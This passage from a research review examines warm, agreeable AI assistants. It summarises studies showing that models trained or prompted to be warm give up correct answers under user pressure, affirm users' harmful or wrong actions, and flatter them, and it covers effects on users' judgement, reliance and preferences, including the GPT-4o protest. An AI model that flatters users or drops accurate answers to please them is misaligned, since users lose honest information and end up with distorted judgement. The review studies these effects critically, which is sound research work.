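Some of their other results suggest that warmth does do some harm. When they trained models on warm replies to a smaller set of examples that resembled the test questions, the models did only slightly worse on trivia, common falsehoods and medicine. But all three models became less honest on a test of whether pressure makes a model contradict the beliefs it otherwise states. Their scores fell by between 9 and 23 points, and in each case a version whose tone varied with the subject scored higher. With the larger set of conversations,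 however, the warm versions scored higher on honesty than those trained on the original replies.

Shi and colleagues also used the Oxford warmth instructions as a system prompt, which involves no training and so cannot cause forgetting. GPT-4o-mini's trivia score fell from 73% to 62%, though some of that fall may reflect chattier wording, because the test required an exact match with the stored answer. Llama-8B's mathematics score rose from 39% to 65%, perhaps because the detailed prompt encouraged it to work through the problems, but its medical reasoning score halved. In a preliminary run, they used preference training to reward empathy in another model, and both its factual recall and honesty got worse.

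The critique makes it hard to attribute all of Oxford's 7 points to warmth, especially in small models. For larger models, the cold versions remain good evidence that the style of the training replies matters. A fair test would train a large model on warm, cold and unaltered versions of the same replies and have it answer in its own words.

### Tests on newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the Oxford comparison on the strongest models of late 2026. *FIGS* (2026), a related test of sycophancy in longer conversations, compares a system prompt for a warm "AI friend" with a factual one. But the factual prompt also tells the model to keep its judgement independent under pressure, so that instruction, rather than the tone, could explain a difference between the two.

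*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* has the same problem, because the instructions for its objective persona cover both tone (not softening corrections so much that they become unclear) and agreement (holding its position under pressure). Comparing this persona with the sycophantic ones therefore cannot isolate the effect of a friendly manner.

Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026) varied personality more systematically in *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*. They had 13 small models play 275 characters, from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators, and respond to users who stated an opinion and asked for agreement. In nine of the models, the more agreeable characters agreed with users more often. The correlation was very strong in Llama-8B, at 0.87 out of a maximum of 1. In GPT-OSS 20B, the largest model, the more agreeable characters tended to agree less often, with a correlation of −0.48.

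Being agreeable in this sense includes avoiding conflict, so agreeable characters predictably agreed more. But most of the models agreed with users less when playing a character than when answering as an ordinary assistant. Llama-8B's rate of agreement fell from 36% to an average of 5%. A model playing a friendly character may therefore still be less sycophantic than one playing no character. The test used opinions, so it doesn't show whether the friendlier characters got more facts wrong.

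Some recent models still adopt users' mistaken beliefs, even though nobody has deliberately made them warm. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) found that all three models it tested sometimes did this. An instruction against sycophancy raised accuracy by up to 7.2 percentage points in one of them, Qwen. All three were more likely to move from an uncertain answer to the user's wrong one when they reasoned before answering.

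Some newer models therefore still have the weakness that warmth made worse in the Oxford models. It is unknown whether warmth still makes it worse in the best current assistants.

### Why warmth and error might go together

The Oxford researchers offer two hypotheses. One is that models pick up the link from human writing. People often soften hard truths or tell white lies to protect a relationship, so friendly wording and a reluctance to contradict tend to appear in the same texts. Training a model to use friendlier wording might then also make it less likely to contradict users. The other is that the raters whose judgements guide preference training sometimes reward a warm reply over a correct one. The model would then have learned to put harmony ahead of accuracy, and further training towards warmth would strengthen that tendency.

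Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, provide some evidence on where the habit begins. They tested 13 versions of models from five families, some after pre-training alone and others after later stages. Dropping a correct answer when the user objects was largely absent after pre-training alone but present in every model that had gone through later training, so learning from human writing alone doesn't seem to produce this behaviour. This doesn't show that raters' preferences cause it, because the later stages also include fine-tuning on example replies. A tendency learned from human writing might also stay hidden until a model learns to act as an assistant.

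Neither hypothesis easily explains the extra mistakes on plain trivia. A user who asks which North African country Yves Saint Laurent was born in has no feelings about the answer for the model to protect. Agreeing with users and getting facts wrong may be separate problems. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) adjusted the internal activity of Gemma-3 in two ways. One made its answers more accurate but did little to stop it giving in to users, and the other made it give in less but hardly changed its accuracy. Warmth training may worsen both problems, perhaps by making the model forget facts and by teaching it to be reluctant to contradict wrong beliefs.

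Warmth and sycophancy seem to be connected inside some models. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) used steering vectors, the method that Kirk and colleagues used to vary a chatbot's sociability. Pushing a model away from sycophancy also made it less warm, even after the researchers had removed the overlap between the vectors for the two traits. A developer who tries to remove sycophancy may therefore make the assistant colder without intending to.

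The right fix depends on the cause. If raters are responsible, a company could change what it rewards. If the model learned the habit from human writing, it might need examples of people who disagree kindly, such as skilled therapists. If much of the loss is ordinary forgetting, as Shi and colleagues believe, changing the tone would do little to restore accuracy.

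## What agreement does to users' judgement and relationships

Besides wrong answers, critics of friendly assistants worry that users may come to rely on the assistant instead of their own judgement or other people. Either can happen without the other. The user who called their sister selfish might become too sure of being right but still talk the quarrel over with friends. Another user might judge a similar quarrel fairly but stop confiding in anyone except the chatbot.

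The main experiments mostly varied whether the assistant agreed with the user, while keeping its tone the same. Their results apply to warm assistants only to the extent that warmth makes an assistant agree more, as it did when the Oxford team's warm models answered users who held false beliefs.

### How often assistants take the user's side

In a March 2026 study in Science, Cheng and colleagues measured how often 11 AI models approved of what a user had done or planned to do. They used 3,027 general requests for advice, 6,560 statements about harmful, dishonest or illegal actions, and 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Another model classified the replies.

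On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They sided with the Reddit poster in 51% of cases. One of these posters had left rubbish in a park with no bins, according to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*. The models also endorsed 47% of the harmful actions, which included pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a piece of work.

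The 49% figure probably understates the gap. People approved of the user's action in 39% of the general requests for advice, and according to the article, the models' rate was 48% higher. If that is a relative increase, the models approved about 58% of the time. But a caption gives the models' results as differences from the 39%, which suggests percentage points. In that case the models approved about 87% of the time, more than twice as often as people.

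Assistants usually side with the user when they take a side, but often they take none. Cheng and her co-authors based these rates only on replies that clearly approved or disapproved, which for a typical model meant 885 of the 3,027 requests for advice. In most of the others, the assistant presumably gave advice without approving or disapproving.

### How agreement affects people in a quarrel

Cheng and her co-authors then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, people imagined themselves in one of four dilemmas based on Reddit posts in which the forum had blamed the poster. Each person read one reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour, and wrote a message to the other person in the dilemma. They then rated how right they had been and how willing they were to make amends.

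In the third experiment, people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. The Decoder describes two of these conversations. One chatbot supported a user's decision not to invite a sister and praised the user's efforts to communicate. The other told a user that leaving out a brother was unjustified and urged them to consider his point of view.

| Experiment | Feeling in the right, after approval | Willingness to make amends, after approval |
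|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, warm or machine-like reply (804 people) | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined dilemma, reply labelled as human or AI (801 people) | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Own conflict, live conversation (800 people) | 25% higher | 10% lower |

The percentages compare people who received approval with people who received disapproval. In the live conversations, the difference was about one point on a seven-point scale for feeling in the right and half a point for making amends. Approval also made people less likely to apologise or admit fault in their messages to the other person. Half of them did so, compared with three-quarters of those who had received disapproval. One reason may be that the approving replies mentioned the other person's perspective less often.

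People rated the replies of the assistant that approved of them 9% to 15% higher for quality, and were 13% more likely to say they would return to it with similar questions. They also trusted its ability 6% to 8% more and its integrity 6% to 9% more. A company that chose between the two assistants on ratings like these, as OpenAI did with its GPT-4o update, would have released the approving one.

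The first experiment also varied whether replies sounded warm and human or neutral and machine-like. Tone made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. A short reply to an imagined dilemma may be too weak a test of tone, so a small effect is still possible. But agreement moved people's sense of being right by about two points on the same scale, and tone is unlikely to matter nearly as much. Making an assistant colder without changing what it approves of would probably do little to protect users' judgement.

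A cold manner might even make approval more convincing. Agreement raised people's trust in the assistant's integrity less when the reply was warm, perhaps because flat approval sounds more impartial. That result was barely statistically significant, so it may not hold up.

In the second experiment, people rated the same replies lower when they believed an AI had written them, but the replies influenced them just as much. The replies had a stronger effect on people who considered the adviser objective. But the researchers did not assign people to see the adviser as objective, and some may have called it objective because it had told them they were right.

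### Disputes over the standard of comparison

Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University criticised the human standard in a July 2026 letter to Science, quoted in Simanaitis (2026), *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*. Meng doubted that highly rated online comments show how people respond to each other in ordinary life, where they also flatter one another. In their reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Cheng and her co-authors agreed that no single human standard is right, because people use the same assistant as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider. They had chosen judges with no stake in the conflict because people often expect an AI to be neutral. Paid online workers gave results similar to the Reddit forum's. The researchers left open whether friends would agree with users more or less than strangers do.

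Meng's criticism applies mostly to the claim that assistants take the user's side more than people do. A friend who hears about the cancelled house move might well say that the sister deserved it, so an assistant could be more agreeable than a stranger on Reddit but no more so than a friend. The criticism is weaker against the experiments, because they compared one assistant with another.

Dana Calacci of Pennsylvania State University thinks the study may understate the problem. Calacci told Scientific American that sycophancy tends to get worse as conversations go on, which suggests that real users meet more agreement than the study found. Calacci also said that changing the pronouns or tone of a Reddit post can reverse a model's moral verdict, but this could make the model either more or less likely to side with the user.

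A more serious limitation is that the experiments had neither a neutral assistant nor a group that used no assistant. After a live conversation, people's average rating of how right they felt was about 5.2 out of 7 with the approving chatbot and 4.2 with the disapproving one, as calculated from the published differences. Approval caused the whole difference if people who had talked to nobody would have scored 4.2, but if they would have scored 5.2, approval changed nothing and the disapproving chatbot made people reconsider.

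Ibrahim and colleagues provide some evidence for the second possibility. They compared an affirming assistant with a neutral one that used the same tone. In a study of 1,099 people, a single conversation with the affirming assistant did not make them blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. The two teams measured somewhat different things, and people often read neutral replies as silent approval, which would shrink the difference between the assistants. Still, part of the effect in Science may come from hearing an objection. If so, an assistant that only stopped agreeing would help less than the main results suggest. To help as much, it would also need to mention the other person's side.

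Nobody judged who was right in the real conflicts. The researchers asked for conflicts similar to examples they supplied, but some participants may have had nothing to apologise for, and becoming surer of that would have improved their judgement. The live conversations show that an assistant can change people's minds about a quarrel, but the imagined dilemmas are better evidence that it can make their judgement worse, if one accepts the forum's verdicts.

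### Politics, self-image and everyday decisions

Agreement can also affect people's political opinions. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments in which 3,285 people discussed political topics with chatbots. According to Tech Policy Press' *What research says about AI sycophancy*, the chatbots were either told to validate the user's beliefs, told to challenge them, or given no special instructions. Short conversations with the validating chatbot left people with more extreme and more certain views, while conversations with the challenging one had the opposite effect. Users of the validating chatbot also rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy.

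The researchers found that one-sided facts in the replies made views more extreme and certain, while validation made the conversation enjoyable. A chatbot could therefore push someone towards an extreme view in a dry tone, by listing only the facts on that person's side. People would have trouble noticing, because participants considered the validating chatbot unbiased and the challenging one highly biased.

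Agreement may also interfere with testing an idea. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), 557 people used a chatbot to help them discover a hidden rule, in a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Some received feedback that fitted the rule they had in mind, and others received feedback that went against it. People doing Wason's puzzle tend to look only for examples that fit their guess and so never find out that it is wrong. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) cites recent work on the puzzle as evidence that using AI may strengthen this habit.

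Conlon and Schwardmann's own results suggest the opposite. They gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money, how much to give to a stranger, and what to predict about the stock market. People first said which way they were leaning. For each decision, they were then randomly assigned to talk to an ordinary chatbot, talk to one instructed to be more sycophantic, or decide without a chatbot.

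The ordinary chatbot favoured the user's side, giving 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it, and was more flattering than critical in all 30 tasks. But people who initially leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than people who had no chatbot. In tasks with a correct answer, the chatbot made people slightly more accurate. The extra-sycophantic version brought people together less, but did not push them further apart than having no chatbot. Of 249 researchers, 82% had predicted that AI advice would drive people apart.

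Conlon and Schwardmann think people learned something from the chatbot and allowed for its bias. If users expect an assistant to be biased in their favour, they can discount its praise and still use the facts it supplies. People who used AI at least weekly moved closer together than less frequent users, which fits this explanation.

The conflict with Rathje and colleagues is smaller than it looks. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, the political experiments found no effect from standard models, and even chatbots with special instructions only sometimes changed attitudes. The risk to political views therefore seems to come mainly from assistants that agree more than standard ones do.

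Quarrels may be different because the assistant has less to contribute. Someone choosing investments can learn about risk from an assistant that also compliments their instincts. In the dispute about the house move, the assistant knows only what the angry sibling has typed. It can still suggest that the sister may have had a reason, but if it doesn't, it has little else to offer that might change the user's mind. None of the 30 decisions concerned a falling-out between people who know each other, so they didn't test this.

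### Whether people turn away from friends and family

Other people can correct an assistant's bad advice if the user still talks to them. Perry, who argued that human empathy is valuable because it takes effort, told Scientific American that people learn from the unpleasant "social friction" of asking others for advice. A friend may sigh, change the subject or ask what the other person said. If an assistant replaces these conversations, the user loses the friend's company and someone who could correct the assistant's advice.

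Ibrahim and colleagues studied this in preregistered experiments with GPT-4o in early 2026. They first asked 228 people to describe a personal situation and rate how important several kinds of support would be, either from someone close to them or from an AI. People wanted much more emotional support from the person than from the AI (d = 0.77), and more recognition of their strengths (d = 0.64), but they valued practical advice about equally from both.

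Next, 391 people discussed a situation of their own with either the affirming assistant or the neutral one. The affirming assistant scored higher for emotional support (d = 0.54) and for recognising people's strengths (d = 0.73), but not for information. It was therefore better at providing the support that people had said they wanted from friends and family.

A third experiment tested whether talking to an affirming assistant changes how people feel about going to a friend afterwards. Before talking to one of the two assistants, 592 people named someone they would normally ask for advice. Those who got the affirming assistant expected to need slightly more effort to make that person understand them (d = 0.18). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the matter enough (d = 0.26). The second result could mean that the assistant had helped, or that users would now skip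 a conversation in which a friend might have disagreed.

To see whether such effects build up, the researchers ran a three-week trial with 1,364 American adults. They randomly assigned each person an affirming, neutral or challenging assistant, or none. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations with it about personal matters. The researchers designed the topics around questionable actions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so that easy agreement could do some harm.

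Compared with the neutral assistant, the affirming one slightly narrowed the gap between how inclined people were to ask the AI for advice and how inclined they were to ask friends and family, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale (d = 0.19). People with the affirming assistant were also slightly less satisfied with their social interactions, averaging 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 (d = 0.20).

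People who used the affirming assistant did not spend less time with others or feel less understood by them, and their emotional wellbeing was no different. Of the four main outcomes the researchers had named in advance, only the preference for advice from the AI clearly differed. The affirming assistant did not reduce people's willingness to accept that they might be wrong (d = 0.01). It also did not make them rate themselves further above the average person (d = 0.06), although Rathje and colleagues had found such an effect after short conversations. Satisfaction with social life was only an exploratory measure, so that result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

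Ibrahim and her co-authors think people became less satisfied because the assistant raised their expectations. People who used the neutral assistant felt 0.56 points more understood by other people than by the AI. With the affirming assistant the gap was only 0.13 points, and those with a smaller gap tended to be less satisfied with their social lives. This explanation is plausible, but the link is a correlation. Someone whose friends were inattentive that month would also have felt less understood by them and less satisfied.

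The main comparisons were with the neutral assistant, so they cannot show whether the affirming assistant lowered people's satisfaction or the neutral one raised it. The neutral assistant was also unlike those most people use, because the researchers used a second step to remove any validating language left in its replies.

The effects were no larger among people with weak social ties or more agreeable personalities. The researchers argue that even small effects could matter when hundreds of millions of people use these products. That is true if the effects last, but three weeks is too short to show whether they grow, level off or fade once the novelty wears off. In a further experiment, a majority chose the affirming assistant after trying all three, so people seem to like being affirmed.

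### A month of daily conversations with ChatGPT

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a longer trial, in which 981 adults used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) reported its effects on loneliness and dependence in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. Shi and colleagues later used the same trial to study whom people want to confide in. Because both papers draw on one experiment, they should not count as independent confirmation of each other.

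The researchers randomly assigned people to use text, a neutral voice with a professional manner, or an engaging voice that was more expressive and responsive. They also assigned each person to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice. People with personal topics might ask for help reflecting on what they were grateful for, while those with impersonal topics might ask how historical events had shaped technology.

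Shi and her co-authors asked people at the beginning and end whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues. People could pick more than one answer. The share who picked a chatbot rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share who picked a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. The change depended on what people had been talking about:

| Topics | Picked a chatbot, before and after | Picked a human, before and after |
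|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% to 43.2% | 82.6% to 72.3% |
| Own choice | 24.9% to 34.4% | 80.5% to 75.1% |
| Impersonal | 20.2% to 19.0% | 83.1% to 81.6% |

The researchers assigned topics at random, so the difference between the personal and impersonal groups is good evidence that personal conversations with an AI make people more willing to have more of them. They asked about preferences, so the result doesn't show that participants confided in their friends any less. Even in the personal group, 72% still picked a human at the end.

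People whose chatbot more often validated their feelings were more likely to pick a chatbot at the end of the trial, and so were people whose chatbot expressed more affection or empathy. But people who shared more of their problems, and so probably gave the chatbot more feelings to validate, were also more likely to pick one. The trial did not vary validation separately, so it cannot show whether validation changed anyone's preference.

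After adjusting for time spent with the chatbot, Fang and her co-authors found that people given personal topics were slightly lonelier at the end of the study than people who chose their own topics, but less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. This suggests that people can be willing to tell a chatbot about a problem without coming to depend on it.

The comparison between the voices is the closest the trial came to a test of warmth. The engaging voice gave empathetic replies more often than the neutral one (43% of messages compared with 29%), and people talked to it slightly longer each day, but it did not leave them worse off, according to OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025). At high levels of use, the neutral voice, rather than the engaging one, was associated with less socialising and more problematic use than text. Text replies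 were empathetic most often, at 47% of messages, and people who used text were more dependent than people who used either voice, so dependence didn't simply rise with the chatbot's warmth.

These comparisons adjust for how long people talked, which the voice itself affected. If an engaging voice does harm by keeping people talking, the adjustment would hide some of that harm. The researchers also excluded people who missed too many tasks or hardly used the chatbot, and many who did not finish. Fewer than 40% of the 2,539 people who enrolled remained in the analysis, and they may have been the ones who got on well with their version.

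People who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier at the end, saw less of other people and were more dependent on the chatbot, even after the researchers adjusted for how they had started. But participants decided for themselves how far to go beyond the five-minute minimum, and those whose month was going badly may have talked for longer, so this doesn't show that chatbots make people lonely. Loneliness and time spent with other people both fell slightly across the trial as a whole. Because every group used a chatbot, either change could have had another cause, such as the season.

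Kirk and colleagues varied a chatbot's sociability directly and found no measurable difference in loneliness or social connection after a month. Together with the three-week trial, this suggests that a month of friendly or affirming conversation changes what people think about confiding in an AI more than it changes their social lives.

### Attachment, addiction and grief

OpenAI's automated analysis of nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions found no sign of emotional engagement in the vast majority of conversations. Such engagement was common only among a small group of heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, who were more likely than others to say they considered ChatGPT a friend. OpenAI acknowledges that figures for the whole platform may not show how these users are affected.

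Researchers who look for harm in this group often borrow ideas from the study of addiction. Fang and her co-authors measured emotional dependence, which includes feeling a need for the chatbot and distress at being separated from it. They also measured problematic use, meaning excessive and compulsive use that damages a person's life. Average scores were low after the first week, at 1.45 for emotional dependence on a scale from 1 to 5, and 1.20 for problematic use on a scale that also started at 1.

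Someone can use an assistant every day, and even miss it, without being addicted. Addiction normally involves a loss of control and continued use despite harm, and asking whether someone would miss a chatbot doesn't establish either. Low average scores also don't rule out addiction in a few people, so the trial doesn't show how many users, if any, are addicted in this sense.

The evidence that people can grieve for a chatbot is stronger. In early 2023 the company behind Replika, an AI companion app, stopped its companions from taking part in erotic role play. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his co-authors studied how users reacted in *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI* (2024). Many users felt that their companion was no longer the same individual, and those who felt this way tended to mourn the old companion and think less of the new one. In further experiments, users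 of companion apps said they felt closer to their AI companion than to their best human friend, and expected to mourn losing it more than losing other products they owned.

Replika's users had chosen an app that offers a relationship, while most people in the OpenAI and MIT trial had never used anything like it. We can't infer from the Replika users' grief how a typical ChatGPT user would feel about a change of tone. But some people also care a great deal about a general assistant's personality, as they showed by protesting when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025.

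Grief over a chatbot shows that a user's comfort can depend on a company's decisions about its product, though it isn't evidence of addiction or even of a mistake, since people also mourn pets and pubs that close. When OpenAI rewrote GPT-4o's instructions to make it flatter people less, most users got a better product. But to someone who confided only in GPT-4o, the change could have felt like a friend turning cold, with nobody else to talk to about it.

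## What users prefer, and what their preferences show

Some users preferred GPT-4o's old manner to what replaced it, and companies look at such preferences when they choose a default personality. Both sides of the dispute over warm assistants tend to think that users agree with them, and each can find support because researchers measure preferences in several ways and often get conflicting results.

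The user who sent their sister a message calling her selfish might say in a survey that an assistant should always mention the other side. After trying two assistants that evening, they might pick the one that took their side. They might keep using it for a year, mostly because it came with their phone. After making up with their sister, they might wish it had asked why she cancelled. All of these answers could be sincere, but each would lead a company to build a different product.

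| Evidence | What it can show | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| What people say they want | Their ideals for an assistant | Vague questions, and the wish to give a respectable answer |
| What people choose after trying | Which replies appeal to them side by side | Short trials, and the researchers' choice of alternatives |
| What people keep using | What suits them in daily life | Habit, price, defaults and limits on access |
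| What people endorse on reflection | Whether they are glad of the replies once they know how things turned out | Faulty memory and hindsight |

Users' later judgment of advice deserves the most weight, because by then they know how things turned out. It also takes the longest to collect. A company can record a thumbs-up within seconds of a reply, but it would have to wait weeks or months to ask whether the advice was good.

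### What people say they want

The Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, surveyed more than 2,000 people in 70 countries about AI and mental health. *Designed to Agree*, from the newsletter Tech and Social Cohesion, reports that 77% wished AI did a better job of offering alternative viewpoints and corrective information. It suggests that this shortfall may therefore be due more to the design of chatbots than to what users want.

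One survey question is weak support for that conclusion. Respondents give up nothing by wishing for something better, and few people would say they want less correct information. Someone might also welcome correction about a medicine's dose but not about their sister.

People also say they want different things from an AI than from a friend. In the survey by Ibrahim and colleagues, respondents wanted practical advice from both but looked mainly to other people for understanding and recognition. A company that took these answers literally would build a plain, practical assistant and leave comfort to friends and family.

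Kumar and colleagues surveyed 148 undergraduates about two kinds of chatbot, a structured coach or counsellor and a warm friend or companion. Many preferred to discuss a personal problem with the friend or an ordinary commercial chatbot rather than the coach. Their preferences varied with their wellbeing and their trust in AI. Warmth may not be the reason for the preference, because a coach may set tasks and ask about progress, and a student could avoid one for that reason alone.

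### What people choose after trying

Ibrahim and colleagues asked 500 American adults each to describe a personal situation on which they wanted advice, then discuss it briefly with three assistants. One affirmed the user's views, one stayed neutral and one challenged the user. The researchers labelled the assistants only as Models A, B and C and varied their order. Participants then picked the one they would most like to continue talking to.

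Most people (273, or 54.6%) chose the affirming assistant, when an even split would have given it a third. Neither the topic nor the order in which people tried the assistants made a clear difference. People who chose the affirming assistant were especially likely to say that it understood them best. They were also more likely than those who chose the challenging one to call their choice the easiest to talk to, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging assistant more often said that theirs gave the most objective advice.

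When people chose between actual assistants, many picked one for its understanding, a quality that a different group had rated as much less important in an AI. Both groups were American adults from the same recruitment service. Perhaps people do not expect to feel understood by a machine but like it when they do.

The result is a limited guide to what a company should build. Each conversation lasted only three turns, which is about long enough to notice whether an assistant is pleasant. Nearly half of the participants chose something other than affirmation. The neutral assistant was plainer than a normal one, so the experiment shows that most people preferred active affirmation to almost none, or to a challenge, but not that they wanted more affirmation than ordinary assistants already give.

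Conlon and Schwardmann tested that directly in an experiment on everyday and financial decisions that compared an ordinary chatbot with a more sycophantic one. Both were more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's initial leaning, by 59 percentage points for the sycophantic version and 29 for the ordinary one. After each conversation, people rated how useful and enjoyable it was, and said whether they would like the same chatbot or a different one for a future conversation. The researchers acted on these choices for a random 1% of participants, which gave everyone a reason to answer truthfully.

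People found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. They also seemed less keen to use it again, but the evidence for that is weaker and could be due to chance. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing assistants may already offer about as much validation as users want.

The two experiments are consistent with each other if people like affirmation only up to a point. But they also involve different situations. Someone deciding how much to invest has a reason to resent empty agreement, because it could cost them money. People describing a quarrel may want it more, but no comparable experiment has yet let them choose between an ordinary assistant and a more affirming one.

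### When validation becomes too much

The point at which people turn against flattery is easier to see in an experiment with more than two or three steps. Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, collected 1,003 usable questionnaires in which people read about conflicts at work or in private life, each followed by an AI's reply. The replies came in five levels:

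- critical, which questioned the user's view in a corrective tone
- neutral, which took no side and sounded impersonal
- affirmative, which offered polite and limited support
- sycophantic, which praised the user and took their side
- hyper-sycophantic, which glorified the user's view

Readers trusted the AI more, and thought it more competent, when its replies were neutral or affirmative than when they were critical. Both ratings fell when the replies became sycophantic. The fall was clearest for conflicts at work and disagreements about tasks.

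Perceived warmth was lowest for the critical replies and generally highest for the affirmative ones. In most settings the gushing replies seemed less warm than the politely supportive ones, but in personal relationship conflicts warmth rose again at the most extreme level. A reader who would find "your judgement is extraordinary" absurd in a budget dispute may take it as loyalty after a row with a partner.

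These results may be compatible with those of Cheng and colleagues, whose participants trusted an approving assistant more than a disapproving one, because that study compared only two kinds of reply. If people trust moderate support more than either criticism or glorification, they could trust an approving assistant more than a disapproving one and still trust a moderately supportive one most. The participants in Yu and Rau's questionnaires also read about conflicts the researchers had chosen, and people probably notice flattery more easily when the quarrel isn't their own.

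Agreement and compliments may have opposite effects on trust. Conlon and Schwardmann describe an experiment by Sun and Wang (2026) on attitudes to self-driving vehicles, in which agreement without flattery increased trust. This is consistent with weak evidence from experiments by Cheng and her co-authors that agreement gains more trust when the tone is flat. If this pattern holds, a company that removes compliments from its assistant but leaves the agreement could increase users' trust without making the assistant more trustworthy.

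Trust is a poor measure of quality. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a study by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar of how a conversational manner affects belief in false information. The more conversational the chatbot was, the more people trusted it, even when its information was, in the researchers' words, "ridiculously wrong". They were also less inclined to think of it as a machine without human intuition. A high trust rating may therefore reflect how an answer sounded, and users who want plain answers could reasonably cite this study as support.

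### Few experiments offer a blunt assistant

Many people who complain about friendly chatbots say they want a blunt one. We can't tell from most of the experiments, including the one with three unlabelled assistants, how many people would like that, because they changed what the assistant agreed with and kept its manners the same. The critical chatbot in the experiments by Cheng and her co-authors was still polite, according to Scientific American. One of those experiments included a machine-like tone, which is not necessarily blunt.

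Yu and Rau varied tone and content together. Their critical replies both challenged the user and sounded corrective, so readers may have disliked the objection, the corrective tone or both. Their neutral replies took no side and also sounded impersonal. Readers may have rated those replies well because they were impartial, because they were impersonal or because they didn't flatter.

The refusals that Qin and colleagues showed to 22 creative writers came closer, and some of the writers enjoyed a harsh one. A larger test could use the four warm or cold replies to the message about the sister. If people chose the warm challenge over the cold affirmation, that would show they mainly wanted kindness, while the opposite choice would show they mainly wanted to be told they were right.

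Participants were not offered a blunt assistant. Until a test includes one, the results can't show that the 54.6% who chose the affirming assistant dislike bluntness, or that those who chose the challenging assistant want rudeness.

### The protest over GPT-4o

Evidence from real use avoids the artificial setting of an experiment, and the best-known example is the reaction to GPT-5. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. Many users publicly asked for GPT-4o back, some under the hashtag #keep4o, and cited its tone and personality. OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers within days and soon made GPT-5 warmer. In February 2026 OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

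Defenders of warm assistants can point to the protest, and critics can point to the 0.1%. Neither measures what users in general prefer.

A protest shows how strongly some people feel, but not how many feel that way. People who liked GPT-5, or had not noticed the change, had no reason to post about it. The complaints also mixed several grievances. A writer who had spent months learning to get good ideas from GPT-4o would have been annoyed to lose it overnight even if the new model had been just as friendly. OpenAI later said that some subscribers had wanted more time to move their work and had also preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

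The 0.1% is misleading in the other direction, because it is a share of all users and most of them could not choose GPT-4o. If one user in twenty was paying for access (an invented figure), 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the option. The default had also changed to a newer model, so subscribers who wanted GPT-4o had to select it, and many people leave defaults alone whatever they think of them. Some of the protesters may also have moved to the newer models because OpenAI had made those models warmer, in which case use of GPT-4o fell partly because the company had met their demand.

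Even taken at face value, 0.1% of the 500 million people who were using ChatGPT each week in the spring of 2025 would be half a million people.

Blind ratings give better evidence on whether the protesters were right. Kumar and colleagues included GPT-4o in their comparison of advice partly because of the campaign to bring it back. The raters who preferred it to GPT-5 did not know which model had written which answer, so loyalty to the older model or annoyance at a sudden change could not explain their preference. But they were judging single answers about self-discipline, and GPT-4o's admirers also used it for things other than advice.

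A company could settle the matter more convincingly than any outsider by offering a random sample of users both models under neutral names, with neither as the default, and checking which one they were still using a month later.

A three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues provides some evidence on whether the appeal of affirmation lasts. People with the affirming assistant consistently rated the conversations as more helpful, felt better after them and were more inclined to act on the advice than people with the neutral or challenging assistant. They also felt increasingly understood by the assistant over the weeks. But the trial doesn't show that they would have kept using it by choice, since the researchers paid them to complete all 12 conversations. The higher helpfulness ratings also didn't mean the advice was better, as an analysis of the replies found that the affirming assistant's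 advice was more self-focused and showed less concern for others.

### What people think of flattery afterwards

People can enjoy a chatbot's praise even when they don't trust it. For the TechRadar article *I find it sycophantic, but it gives me dopamine hits*, Becca Caddy talked to people who liked their chatbot's encouragement. One, whom the article calls Claire, found ChatGPT "sycophantic to the point of being untrustworthy" but enjoyed its approval even while rolling her eyes. Another, Luca, used a chatbot's encouragement to get through a bad period at work, knowing at the time that it was only confirming what he already thought.

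Rehani and colleagues found that people recognise heavy flattery when asked about it, which makes it harder to say that people choose affirming assistants only because they are fooled. Participants rated chatbots designed to be highly sycophantic as far more sycophantic than restrained ones (d = 2.32). In other experiments, however, people called assistants objective when the assistants merely echoed their views. Perhaps people notice exaggerated praise but mistake agreement with their own opinions for good sense.

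Everyone in Caddy's article who had relied heavily on a chatbot during a difficult time eventually stopped liking its validation. Maddy, who had used one to complain about a break-up, began to feel that it was mimicking her. Luca turned down the personality settings. Abbey had been discussing a difficult manager with hers. When she pasted in a conversation, the chatbot took the manager's side by mistake, and she concluded that it would agree with whoever seemed to be talking.

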